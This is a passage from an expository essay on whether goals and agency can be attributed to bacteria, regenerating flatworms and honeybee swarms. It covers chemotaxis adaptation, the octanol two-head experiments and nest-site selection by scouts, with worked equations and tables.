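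A slower process then cancels the response. An enzyme called CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and another, CheB, removes methyl groups, mainly from active receptors. When an attractant has made many receptors inactive, CheB therefore removes fewer methyl groups while CheR keeps adding them. Methylation builds up until the receptors are as active as before and the cell tumbles at its usual rate again, although the attractant is still there. This return is called adaptation.

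Methylation serves as a short memory because it changes more slowly than attractant binding. The amount of bound attractant depends on the current concentration, while the number of methyl groups depends on the concentration a few seconds earlier. The difference between them determines how often the cell tumbles.

### Why the activity returns to exactly the same level

The tumbling rate returns almost exactly to its old value over a wide range of concentrations, which is harder to explain than a partial return. Earlier models reproduced this only if the reaction rates had very particular values. In *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, Barkai and Leibler (1997) proposed a mechanism that needs no such tuning. They assumed that CheR always works at full speed and that CheB acts only on active receptors. The first assumption is plausible because there is only about one CheR molecule for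 every twenty receptor complexes, according to biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*.

Let *M* be the amount of methylation and *A* the activity of the receptors. CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate *R*, and CheB removes them at a rate proportional to the activity, *B* × *A*. (In the full model removal levels off at high activity, and this simpler form holds when activity is low.) Methylation then changes at the rate

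d*M*/d*t* = *R* − *B* × *A*

Methylation stops changing only when *A* = *R*/*B*. If activity is below that level, methylation increases and raises it, and if activity is above that level, methylation decreases and lowers it. The attractant concentration does not appear in the equation, so the resting activity is the same in rich and poor surroundings. If CheB also acted on inactive receptors, the resting activity would depend on the concentration.

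Suppose, for example, that activity equals methylation minus attractant, in arbitrary units, and that *R* is 1 and *B* is 0.1 per second, so *R*/*B* is 10. A cell with 30 units of methylation and 20 of attractant has an activity of 10, so its methylation stays steady. If the attractant jumps to 24, activity drops to 6 and the cell tumbles less. Methylation then grows by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 units a second at first, and more slowly as activity recovers. Activity is back to 8 after about 7 seconds and to 9 after about 14, and it settles at 10, with methylation at 34.

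If the attractant instead rises steadily by 0.2 units a second, as it might during a run towards food, activity settles at 8 for as long as the rise continues. A rise twice as steep would double the shortfall. Activity therefore depends on how fast the concentration is changing, not on how high it is. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes this behaviour in engineering terms, as that of a differentiator that also smooths out rapid noise.

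Engineers call this loop integral feedback, because the correction is a running total, or integral, of past errors. Here the error is the gap between *R*/*B* and the actual activity, and methylation equals its starting amount plus *B* times the sum of all the gaps since then. The running total keeps its value when the error reaches zero, so the correction can persist with no error left. If the correction depended only on the present error, it would shrink as the error shrank, and some error would have to remain to sustain it. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback and argued that any mechanism that adapts perfectly without fine tuning must contain some form of it.

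### Changing the amount of CheR

Barkai and Leibler's model predicts that changing the amount of an enzyme changes the resting activity *R*/*B* but not the cell's ability to return to it. When they randomly doubled or halved every reaction rate and concentration in their simulations, over 80 per cent of the altered networks still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested the prediction in living cells. They engineered *E. coli* so that an added chemical set the level of CheR, and filmed the cells before and after a saturating dose of attractant. biocircuits read the following selection of values off their graphs. Precision is the ratio of the tumbling rate before the dose to the rate after adaptation, so 1 means the rate returned exactly to its original value.

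| CheR (normal = 1) | Tumbles per second | Minutes to adapt | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 22 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 13 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 2.2 | 0.50 | 4.9 | 0.83 |
| 3.3 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| 5.7 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

As CheR increased roughly fifteenfold, the tumbling rate more than tripled and adaptation became 22 times faster, but precision stayed within about 20 per cent of 1 and showed no steady trend. The equation also explains most of the change in speed. A saturating dose makes nearly all the receptors inactive, so *A* is close to zero and methylation grows at rate *R*. Doubling CheR should therefore roughly halve the adaptation time, as it does over most of the table.

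Adaptation becomes incomplete at high concentrations. Each receptor has only four or five sites for methyl groups, and Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) found in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* that cells recover less of their activity as these sites fill up. In their simulations, cells that recovered only 60 per cent of their activity climbed a gradient almost as fast as cells that adapted perfectly, but were more spread out around the peak.

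### One loop inside another

Adaptation alone would not lead a cell to food, because it restores the same tumbling rate in rich and poor surroundings. The cell also needs a second, larger feedback loop that runs through its surroundings. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that each change of direction affects what the cell will sense next. Adaptation, the inner loop, keeps the receptors sensitive over about five orders of magnitude of concentration, so that this outer loop can work.

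Both loops act within the life of a single cell, but selection shaped them over many generations, as it did the control of body temperature in mammals. Segall describes experiments in unstirred cultures in which bacteria that swim towards oxygen outgrew strains that could not swim. Where food is evenly mixed rather than patchy, there is no gradient to follow, and theoretical work suggests that strains without chemotaxis could do better.

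Selection could also have favoured a loop that needs no fine tuning because cells contain so few CheR molecules that chance makes the number vary even between genetically identical cells. Barkai and Leibler point out that these cells differ in how often they tumble and how fast they adapt, but all of them adapt. A mechanism that required an exact amount of CheR would fail in many of them. Neumann and colleagues suggest that the failure of adaptation at high concentrations may also have been useful, because large amounts of serine and cysteine slow the cells' growth, and poor adaptation keeps cells from gathering where those amounts are present. They did not test whether it evolved for that reason.

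We can predict from the mechanism how a cell will respond to anything that affects its receptors, without mentioning food. Knowing that the cell's goal is to find food helps more with guessing which chemicals affect the receptors. Attractants tend to be nutrients and repellents tend to be harmful, but Segall reports that this pattern is only approximate. Cells also swim towards MeAsp, which is chemically related to the amino acid aspartate but which they cannot digest.

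### A dip between two patches of food

Suppose a bacterium is in a small patch of food, with a much richer patch a few millimetres away and a stretch of poorer water between them. Any run into the poorer water lowers the concentration at its receptors, and the richer patch beyond has no effect on how long the run lasts. The bacterium might still cross by a series of random runs, but it cannot cross *because* the other side is better, since that would require some state of the cell to depend on a concentration it has not encountered. Its direction after each tumble is random, not chosen, and the cell contains no record of the alternatives.

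Rats can do better than the bacterium. In *"Insight" in Rats* (1930), Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik trained rats on a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to food. The short and medium paths shared their last stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, most rats that ran into the block on the short path went back and took the long path without first trying the medium one. If they had simply preferred the next shortest path, they would have taken the medium one.

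Behaviour like this could have other explanations, as with *Portia* spiders, so brain recordings are useful. In *Neural ensembles in CA3 transiently encode paths forward of the animal at a decision point* (2007), Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from cells in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is at particular places. When a rat paused at a fork, the places this activity represented moved ahead of the animal, first down one path and then the other. This is good evidence that rats represent alternatives before acting, though it does not show how they evaluate them.

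Beni and Friston describe the contrast as a difference in "temporal depth", meaning how far into the past or future a system's model of the world extends. On their account, a goal in the full sense is a future state that the system intends and may fail to bring about. The bacterium's comparison extends about four seconds into the past and not at all into the future.

### Does the bacterium represent anything?

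Philosophers disagree about whether the bacterium represents even the present. Fulda starts from the assumption that biological agency does not require mental representation. An amoeba hunting other single-celled organisms uses entirely different mechanisms from a cheetah chasing a gazelle, but he thinks the same kind of goal explains both chases. He also mentions *Stentor roeseli*, a single-celled organism that responds to an irritant by switching between several kinds of avoidance in a non-random order.

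The opposing view can start from the fact that the methyl groups carry information about recent concentrations, which the cell uses. Macnab and Koshland wrote of a rudimentary "memory", in quotation marks, and left open whether the likeness to nervous systems was more than formal. Ruth Millikan's *Biosemantics* (1989) offers a theory on which such states can be real representations. On her account, a state represents the condition that must hold for the parts of the organism that use it to do what they evolved to do. Her example is a bacterium with tiny internal magnets that pull it along the Earth's magnetic field, down into water with little oxygen. She argues that the pull represents the direction of such water, and that a nearby bar magnet can make it misrepresent. By the same reasoning, Macnab and Koshland's *Salmonella* misrepresented their surroundings when they swam smoothly through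 evenly mixed serine as if climbing a gradient.

Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), thinks this counts too many states as representations. If a state merely varies with a stimulus and helps the organism, biologists can explain everything the state does without calling it accurate or inaccurate. He reserves the term for capacities like seeing an object as the same size at different distances, and accepts that simpler organisms can act without them. The equation for methylation gives him some support, since biologists can use it to predict the smooth swimming in mixed serine without calling that swimming a mistake. But Millikan's theory concerns what the mechanism evolved to do, which the equation doesn't describe. Even on her account, the bacterium would represent only whether conditions are improving, not a route it might take.

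Enactive philosophers, who explain mind through the way living things maintain themselves, describe the bacterium's behaviour in terms of significance instead of representation. Evan Thompson, in *Mind in Life* (2007), argues that sugar is food only in relation to a bacterium's metabolism, so a cell swimming towards it is responding to what the sugar means for its survival. The chemistry fits this account better for some attractants than for others. Segall reports that cells respond to oxygen only if their respiratory machinery is working, and that their response to glucose may depend on taking the sugar in. Aspartate only has to bind to a receptor, so cells also follow MeAsp, which doesn't feed them.

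## A flatworm that regrows its head: are cells, tissues and bodies all agents?

*E. coli* controls only its own movement, but an animal's cells together build a body far larger than any one of them. In planarians, flatworms up to about two centimetres long, the cells can also rebuild it. If a planarian's head and tail are cut off, the trunk grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back, and growth stops when the worm is complete. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* reports that biologists have documented almost every conceivable cut, and that most of the pieces became whole worms. Regeneration therefore shows both persistence and plasticity. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, concludes from this and similar cases that cells, tissues and bodies are all agents, with goals of different sizes.

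Biologists can explain much of the process without mentioning goals. Stem cells called neoblasts multiply after an injury and produce every type of cell the worm needs. As *A functional genomics screen in planarians reveals regulators of whole-brain regeneration* summarises, proteins called Wnts promote tail growth, and at a front-facing wound other proteins, including Notum, block the Wnts so that a head can form. Levin's group also studies an electrical influence. Every cell has a voltage across its membrane, and channels called gap junctions let ions pass between neighbouring cells, so one cell's voltage affects the next.

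### Two heads after three days in octanol

Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, tested what happens when these channels close briefly. The team from Levin's laboratory cut trunks from genetically identical *Dugesia japonica* worms and kept them for three days in water containing octanol, an alcohol that blocks gap junctions. The trunks then regrew in plain spring water. Three weeks after the cut, a quarter of them had a head at each end, 72 per cent looked normal, and the rest had irregular shapes and no eyes. In later rounds, the team cut off both ends again and varied the liquid.

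| Worm before the cut | Liquid after the cut | Trunks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Octanol, then water | Nearly 600 | 25% two-headed |
| Two-headed | Water | 100 | All two-headed |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Water | 155 | 23% two-headed |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% two-headed |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080, a drug that changes cell voltage | 102 | 34% one-headed |
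| Two-headed | The drug's solvent alone | 102 | All two-headed |
| Normal-looking after octanol | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% two-headed |

Octanol leaves the worm's tissues within a day, so it was long gone when two-headed worms regrew two heads in plain water. Levin's group had already seen this in 2010. The surprising result was in the third row, where worms that looked normal after treatment did not always regrow one head. Experimenters usually assume that such animals were unaffected by the treatment, but unaffected worms would have regrown one head every time.

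When the team again cut the worms that had regrown one head, about a quarter grew a second head in each further round. Each normal-looking worm therefore seems to keep a one-in-four chance of growing a second head. If about a quarter of the original normal-looking group had already been bound to grow one and the rest had been unaffected, further cuts would have produced no more two-headed worms. Two-headed worms never changed back on their own, so the share with one head would shrink by a quarter per round, to about 24 per cent after five rounds.

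Spontaneous two-headedness cannot explain these numbers. Morokuma and colleagues estimate in *Planarian regeneration in space* that their laboratory had seen about 15,000 untreated worms of this species in five years, none of them two-headed. Sluys and Stocchino (2017) object in *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* that two-headed planarians arise spontaneously in stock cultures. Levin's group replied in *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration* that most of the cited cases came from other species. The dispute matters for the single two-headed worm that came back from a space flight, but hardly for a rate of one in four. Silencing the genes for three gap-junction proteins also produces two heads, so the effect is not specific to octanol.

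### A difference in voltage that the anatomy does not reveal

Durant and colleagues looked for a physical difference between the normal-looking worms and untreated ones. In both groups, genes typical of heads were active only at the front, a gene typical of tails was most active at the back, and dividing stem cells had the usual distribution. A voltage-sensitive dye did reveal a difference. In ordinary worms, head cells are depolarised compared with tail cells, meaning that their interior is less negative. In treated worms that later grew two heads, the tail was depolarised too. The team concentrated on those worms, so the measurements do not show whether tail voltage predicts which worms will grow a second head. The dye also shows only the outermost layers of cells.

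Changing the voltage gave stronger evidence than measuring it. The drug SCH-28080 makes the inside of planarian cells more negative by blocking an ion pump. It turned a third of the two-headed worms into one-headed ones, which stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. It also almost eliminated second heads in the normal-looking group. These results also count against a genetic explanation, because a mutation should survive a drug that only shifts voltage. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* raises the possibility that mutated stem cells cause heritable two-headedness, but it concerns a different kind of flatworm.

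No single cell could hold this information. Whether a voltage is typical of a head depends on voltages elsewhere in the body, and the tendency to grow two heads survives in a trunk that has lost both ends. But the worm may not be storing anything as detailed as a body plan. In Durant and colleagues' model, a front-to-back signal normally keeps the rear from forming a head. Octanol interrupts the signal, and the depolarised tail then prevents it from resuming, so after the next cut the rear grows a head or a tail at random. If the model is right, the normal-looking worms have lost a memory of the normal pattern without acquiring a new one.

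### Agency in degrees

In their two-part article *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) define an agent as a system that can promote its goals. This covers cells, organisms and companies, and even viruses and thermostats. The definition resembles the broad one, but they add that agency and intelligence come in degrees. Persistence and plasticity are enough at the low end. More substantial agents correct themselves by negative feedback, and the most advanced model the world and themselves.

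Levin calls the size of an agent's goals its cognitive light cone, the region of space and time in which a departure from those goals can prompt it to act. For a bacterium, this region extends a few micrometres and a few seconds. Regenerating tissue corrects the shape of a whole worm over several weeks, and a person may work for something that will happen in another country after her death. On this view, a collection of parts is an agent to the extent that the parts work together towards goals of a different scale from their own. For example, each cell in a headless worm's trunk regulates its own salt content, while the cells together regrow the head.

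Levin had set out a similar position with Dennett in *Cognition All the Way Down* (2020), an essay for the magazine Aeon. Their agents need not be conscious or have minds, but must be able to use information for tasks such as preserving themselves. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) find it unclear whether these agents are meant to have real goals or only to act as if they do. They are surprised to see Dennett's name on the essay, since he usually justified talk of goals by how well it predicts. *Mind Everywhere* comes close to Dennett's usual answer. It holds that a goal exists wherever methods built around goals give good prediction and control, and that detecting agency depends on the observer. Bourrat and Barron consider cells much better candidates for having goals than tissues, most of which die if moved without being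 reconnected.

Levin and Resnik also offer a practical sign of agency, which is how much an experimenter can achieve with little intervention. They cite an experiment in which a treatment during the first 24 hours led a vertebrate to regrow a leg over a year and a half. Nobody had to direct the cells at each step, so the cells themselves must have been able to build the leg. But a small push can also topple a long row of dominoes. To show that cells are correcting their course towards a result, an experimenter has to disturb them along the way and see whether they still reach it.

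Vandenberg, Adams and Levin did this in 2012 with tadpoles whose jaws and gill arches were misshapen or in the wrong place. Over several months these structures moved towards their normal positions, along paths they do not take in normal development. Because their tissues reached a similar result by a different route, the tadpoles are better evidence of goal-directedness than the leg, though they do not show that any tissue represented the finished face.

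### Cancer as a return to smaller goals

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), Levin applies the idea of a light cone to cancer. He argues that gap junctions enlarge the goals of cells because a signal that arrives through one doesn't show which cell it came from, so neighbours respond to each other's conditions as if to their own. A cell that loses these connections returns to smaller goals, such as its own survival and division, and the rest of the body becomes its environment. On this account, cancer cells have smaller selves than healthy cells but are no more selfish.

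The usual explanation of cancer is selection within the body. Cells whose mutations make them divide faster or resist death leave more copies, even though the tumour may kill the animal, much as the *t* haplotype spreads even though it harms mice. This is compatible with Levin's account, because a mutation could break the connections. But Levin's account also suggests treating cancer by restoring the cells' electrical state, without killing them or repairing their DNA.

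Chernet, Adams and colleagues tried this in tadpoles in 2016. They used a mutant cancer gene to cause tumour-like growths, and light-activated proteins to make cells more negative inside. When they switched on the light, fewer growths formed, and existing ones regressed more often. Voltage can thus counteract a cancer gene that is still present. This is medically interesting whether or not the cells' goals have changed. The link between cancer and lost connections is much older than the theory. In 1966 Werner Loewenstein and Yoshinobu Kanno reported that cells in liver tumours lacked the electrical coupling found in normal liver.

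### Watson's test for wholes

Levin's account leaves open how to tell whether a whole is more of an agent than its parts. Richard Watson, who studies evolution and computation, proposed a measure in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2024). What suits one part often makes things worse for another. Watson suggests that a whole has agency of its own to the extent that it can resolve such conflicts by giving up short-term gains for larger long-term ones.

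In a simple example, three cells sit in a row, and each can form either head or tail tissue. Each pair of matching neighbours adds 2 points to the total, and each head cell adds 1. If all three form tail tissue, the total is 4. Switching an end cell to head tissue lowers the total to 3, because it breaks a match. Switching the middle cell as well brings it back to 4, and switching the last one raises it to 7. If each cell switches only when doing so immediately raises the total, the row stays at 4, so this rule cannot produce a row that goes through 3 to reach 7.

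Random switching could also take the row through the dip, just as random runs could take a bacterium across poor water to a richer patch. Watson therefore adds that the ability should belong to the system itself, for example because past experience has changed the connections between its parts. In neural network models, strengthening the links between parts that are often in the same state can make good overall arrangements easier to reach, even though no part represents the arrangement.

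This criterion is more demanding than persistence and plasticity, and it makes agency measurable in principle. The planarian experiments do not apply it. To apply it, biologists would have to measure how well the cells are doing at each stage of regrowth and show that they pass through worse states on the way to better ones for reasons other than chance.

### The case against biological agency

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue in *Biological agency* (2025) that evolved feedback across several scales explains everything that agency is supposed to explain. Levin and Resnik accept that every goal-directed process has a physical mechanism, so they are not the paper's main target, but several of its objections still apply to them.

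One objection is that attributing goals can be circular. If a stem cell matures, an observer can say that maturing was its goal, but if it dies instead, the observer could just as easily say that death was. Animals also tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances. DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that attributing a goal explains nothing unless something other than the outcome identifies the goal. For example, saying that a wound closes because the body aims to heal it doesn't help predict when healing will fail and a tumour will form.

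They also reject the argument that agency must come in degrees because minds evolved gradually. Flight evolved gradually too, but it would be unhelpful to say that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little. Their example of a whole influencing its parts is close to Levin's own subject. Channels in a nerve cell's membrane affect the cell's voltage, and the voltage in turn opens and closes the channels. This is ordinary feedback, and calling the voltage an agent would add nothing.

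The two-headed worms are a difficult case for both sides. DiFrisco and Gawne equate the goals of simple organisms with what natural selection has favoured, and they challenge their opponents to show that agency ever implies different goals. A worm that regrows two heads every time reliably reaches a result that selection presumably never favoured. They could reply that an evolved mechanism is working in abnormal conditions, as when insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. That reply explains why the worm has the mechanism, but predicting what a particular worm will regrow also requires knowing the mechanism's current state.

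Philip Ball makes a similar reply in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He thinks DiFrisco and Gawne have made a category error, because agency is something to explain, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice, and does not compete with molecular explanations. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares but predicts almost nothing about a particular chase, which depends on how hungry the fox is and what it has learned. Ball hopes for a theory of how organisms combine such factors and settle conflicts between goals.

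The biologist Sonia Sultan also answers the critique, which attacks her work, in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026). She says that by agency she means the physical results of natural processes, without any conscious desire, and that it is a testable hypothesis that agency in this sense exists. The article is sympathetic to agency but concedes that no existing theory of it provides a research programme. Ball's and Sultan's replies therefore make a better case that agency exists than that the concept is useful.

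### Did talk of goals lead to new experiments?

Levin and Resnik argue that describing tissues as agents is useful. They say that knowing the molecules was not enough to make their discoveries, which came from applying ideas about minds to tissues. One test is whether the agency description led to an experiment that a mechanistic account would not have suggested.

The answer is no for the electrical experiments in general. Durant and colleagues themselves quote the biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who suggested early in the twentieth century that differences in electrical potential might determine which end of an animal regrows a head. He also suggested that worms with abnormal heads could help test this. By the early 1950s, Gordon Marsh and H. W. Beams had used electric currents to change the polarity of regenerating flatworm pieces. Durant and colleagues chose the drug SCH-28080 because earlier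 results had shown that it shifts voltage and suppresses head regrowth.

The agency view can more plausibly take credit for the recutting of normal-looking worms. Others had treated such animals as having escaped the treatment's effects, but Levin's group cut them again while investigating whether tissues keep a memory of the body's pattern. Mechanistic biology already had a similar idea, though. In 1957 Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner showed that a brief, strong dose of a chemical could switch on the lactose-digesting genes of *E. coli*, and that a dose too weak to switch them on could then keep them on for many generations. DiFrisco and Gawne use the same genes to illustrate multistability, the capacity of one system to settle into any of several states. Someone looking for a hidden switch could have had the same reason to recut the worms, and Durant and colleagues describe the worm's voltage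 pattern as a switch with two stable states.

A mechanistic model from the same laboratory, presented in *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (Pietak, Bischof and colleagues, 2019), describes how worms transport the chemical signals that distinguish head from tail. It also correctly predicted the results of cuts that nobody had yet tried, without attributing goals to the tissue.

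The agency description therefore seems to have helped one group think of a good experiment, although another way of thinking could have led to it. Rorot (2026) describes this kind of help in *Looking for keys in model organisms*. Researchers start from what they know about nervous systems and look for the same properties in other tissues, partly because of experimental results and partly by stipulation. This can lead to good experiments, but using the borrowed properties as evidence about brains would be circular.

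A clearer success for the agency view would need an experiment that makes sense only if tissues resemble agents in some further way. Levin and Resnik list training among the methods that might work on cells. If experimenters could change a tissue's growth by training it with rewards, and this was easier than altering its genes or voltages, the agency view would have led them to a method that an account of Wnts and gap junctions does not suggest.

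## A honeybee swarm that chooses a home

Biologists need dyes and electrodes to follow the electrical signals between a flatworm's cells, but they can watch honeybees signal to one another on the open surface of a swarm, where each bee can be marked and filmed. In late spring or early summer, a crowded colony divides. The old queen leaves with at least half of the workers, and up to 10,000 bees settle in a cluster on a nearby branch. Several hundred of the oldest workers, the scouts, search for a hollow tree or another cavity. Within a few days the whole swarm flies to one of the sites they have found, usually the best one.

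### From the first scout to take-off

A scout that finds a suitable cavity returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, circles back, and repeats the circuit. The angle of the run shows the direction of the site, and its length shows the distance. Scouts dance longer for better sites. According to American Scientist's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (2006), a scout's first dance has 100 or more circuits for an excellent site but a dozen or so for a mediocre one.

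She dances again after each further visit to the site, with about 15 fewer circuits than the time before. This decline magnifies the effect of differences in site quality. A scout that starts with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, while one that starts with 30 performs only 30 + 15 = 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in the total. Scouts that follow a dance inspect the site themselves before they dance for it. The group supporting a site grows as long as it gains recruits faster than it loses members.

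The move begins when enough scouts gather at one site. Thomas Seeley, a biologist at Cornell University, and his colleagues noticed that swarms started preparing for flight once 15 or more bees were visible together at a nest box. Scouts spend most of their time at the cluster, so about 150 were visiting the box. The scouts then return and press against other bees while vibrating their wing muscles, which prompts the rest to warm up for flight. To test whether this quorum triggers the move, the team put five identical boxes side by side so that the scouts spread out among them. Four swarms needed 442 minutes on average to take off, compared with 196 when there was one box.

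The warm-up can start before the dancers agree on a site, but they usually agree by the time it ends. Swarms that took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for different sites could not fly away together and had to settle again.

### A comparison that no scout makes

In *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees*, Seeley and Buhrman (1999) labelled every bee in three swarms and filmed all their dances. Only 2 to 4 per cent of the bees danced. They advertised 13 sites in one swarm, 5 in another and 11 in the third, and the winning sites were the ninth, second and seventh to be reported. Most dancers for losing sites stopped dancing. Only a few switched to the winning site, whereas switching should have been common if scouts compared sites and changed their minds.

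Most bees in a swarm never visit any site, and most of those that do visit only one, as *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* points out. A scout's dance therefore depends on how good her own site is, not on how it ranks among the others. Competition between groups of dancers ranks the sites, because all the groups recruit from the same limited pool of uncommitted scouts. As the group with the longest dances recruits more of these scouts, the other groups lose members faster than they gain them, even though those members may never have seen the better site.

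A swarm comes close to modelling alternatives, since its dances represent several sites at once and it compares them before it moves. It has no integrated viewpoint, because no bee or part of the cluster holds the whole comparison. Unlike the chess player, neither the swarm nor any bee in it predicts how the colony would fare in each cavity. Scouts respond to features such as volume and entrance size, presumably because colonies in the cavities they prefer survived more often.

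### Five nest boxes on a treeless island

Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well swarms choose on Appledore Island in Maine, which has almost no natural cavities. They first had to make a box that bees would accept but not prefer. A 40-litre box with a small entrance attracted many scouts, while a 15-litre box attracted few. When they widened the large box's entrance from 15 to 60 square centimetres, scouts deserted it, and one swarm took off towards the small box within an hour. This showed that the small box was acceptable and that the swarm's behaviour was plastic, since it changed course when its preferred site got worse.

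The main experiment offered each of five swarms one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes. Four swarms chose the large box. If swarms chose at random, at least four of the five would pick the large box less than 1 per cent of the time. In the first trial, the swarm chose the large box even though scouts had found one of the small boxes nearly four hours before they found the large one.

### Stop signals between rival dancers

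When two sites are equally good, neither gets longer dances, so dance length cannot decide between them. Seeley and five co-authors (2011) found that scouts also interfere with one another's dances. To give a stop signal, a scout butts her head against a dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. One signal rarely has an immediate effect, but dancers that received several stopped within about 36 seconds on average. The signals clustered near the ends of dances, even long ones, which suggests that they caused the dancers to stop.

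The team tested two swarms, one at a time, giving each a choice between two identical boxes and marking scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other. While a swarm was still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. In this phase 66 per cent of dancers received signals, compared with 26 per cent in two other swarms that had only one box. After a quorum had formed, scouts signalled to dancers of both colours about equally. This probably helps bring all the scouts back to the cluster before the swarm leaves.

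A small example shows why the signals matter. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, build on equations from the stop-signal study. Let *A* and *B* be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and *U* the share that is uncommitted. Then *A* changes at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *γU* − *αA* + *ρUA* − *βAB*

and *B* changes in the same way, with *A* and *B* swapped. The four terms stand for discovery, abandonment, recruitment and stop signals. Suppose that there are 300 scouts and that the hourly rates are 0.1 for discovery (*γ*), 0.5 for abandonment (*α*) and 1.5 for recruitment (*ρ*). Site A starts with a small lead.

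| Time | Scouts for A and B without stop signals (*β* = 0) | Scouts for A and B with stop signals (*β* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 110 and 100 | 110 and 100 |
| 5 hours | 111 and 104 | 91 and 67 |
| 10 hours | 110 and 105 | 115 and 48 |
| Final level | 108 and 108 | 189 and 11 |

Stop signals remove equal numbers of scouts from both groups, *βAB* in each equation, but they help the leader by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the lead, *A* − *B*, grows at the rate *ρU* − *α*. Without stop signals, the groups balance when 28 per cent of scouts are uncommitted. Each committed scout then brings in 1.5 × 0.28 = 0.42 recruits an hour, which is less than the abandonment rate of 0.5, so any lead shrinks. With stop signals, two equal groups would leave 48 per cent uncommitted, and each committed scout would bring in 0.71 recruits an hour,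 so any lead would grow.

The deadlock breaks when *β* exceeds 4*αγρ*/(*ρ* − *α*)², which is 0.3 in this example. The winning site then depends on which group happens to get ahead.

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, showed that the same mechanism can make a swarm wait when both sites are poor. They set the discovery and recruitment rates equal to a site's value *v* and the abandonment rate to 1/*v*, so the threshold for the stop-signal rate becomes 4*v*³/(*v*² − 1)². This is about 0.9 for two sites of value 5 and 3.6 for two sites of value 2. A swarm with a stop-signal rate of 2 would therefore quickly choose one of the good sites at random, but would stay undecided between the poor ones, with some scouts still free to search. In a simulation, an undecided swarm like this chose a better third site that scouts discovered later. The experiment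 with identical boxes did not test this prediction.

Reina and colleagues found that the amount of signalling needed to break a deadlock rises with the square of the number of equally good sites, but that frequent signalling can commit a swarm to an inferior site. They suggest that scouts could avoid both problems by signalling little at first and more over time.

### Why scouts must both follow and judge

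In *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008) asked how much scouts should influence one another. They simulated 200 scouts and five sites with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10, so that the best two were hard to tell apart. One setting controlled how much a scout's choice of site to inspect depended on other scouts' dances, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). Another controlled how accurately she judged the site. At the inaccurate setting, scouts were wrong by a factor of two or more about half the time.

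The team ran each combination 250 times and counted a site as the winner if it had more than twice as many dancers as any other site and more than a fifth of all scouts were dancing.

| Influence of others' dances | Best site won, accurate scouts | Best site won, inaccurate scouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 3% |

The scouts' influence on one another mattered far more than accuracy. In nearly all the remaining runs no site won, so scouts that paid little attention to one another failed to agree but rarely agreed on a bad site.

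Scouts also did worse when they only followed one another. When the team made dance length independent of site quality, as if scouts joined dances without judging the site, the scouts still reached agreement, but on whichever site happened to attract early support. In one run this was the second-worst site. List and colleagues compare this to diners who choose the fullest restaurant because they assume the others know something. Real scouts avoid the problem because they follow dances to decide where to look, but judge the site for themselves when deciding how long to dance.

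The model has no stop signals, yet its scouts usually agree when influence is high. This suggests that swarms need stop signals mainly when the best sites are equally good.

### Ants and the decoy nest

If an agent is rational in the economists' sense, adding an unattractive option should not change its preference between two others. Many animals, including people, fail this test. Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt applied it to whole colonies of *Temnothorax* ants in *Rationality in Collective Decision-Making by Ant Colonies* (2009). Like honeybees, these ants send out scouts and move when a quorum forms. They prefer dark nests with small entrances, so the experimenters offered them a choice between a darker nest and one with a smaller entrance. They then added a decoy, a third nest that was clearly worse than one of the two but not clearly worse than the other. The decoy did not change the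 colonies' preference.

In *Emergence of Group Rationality from Irrational Individuals* (2011), Takao Sasaki and Pratt gave similar choices to colonies and to lone ants. The decoy shifted the preferences of the lone ants but not those of the colonies, probably because a lone ant has to visit several nests, and one nest can affect how she judges the next. Most ants in a colony visit only one nest, so they have nothing to compare it with. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes simulations of a related species in which each worker accepts or rejects a nest by her own threshold. The simulated colonies chose well as long as these thresholds varied, even though no worker compared nests.

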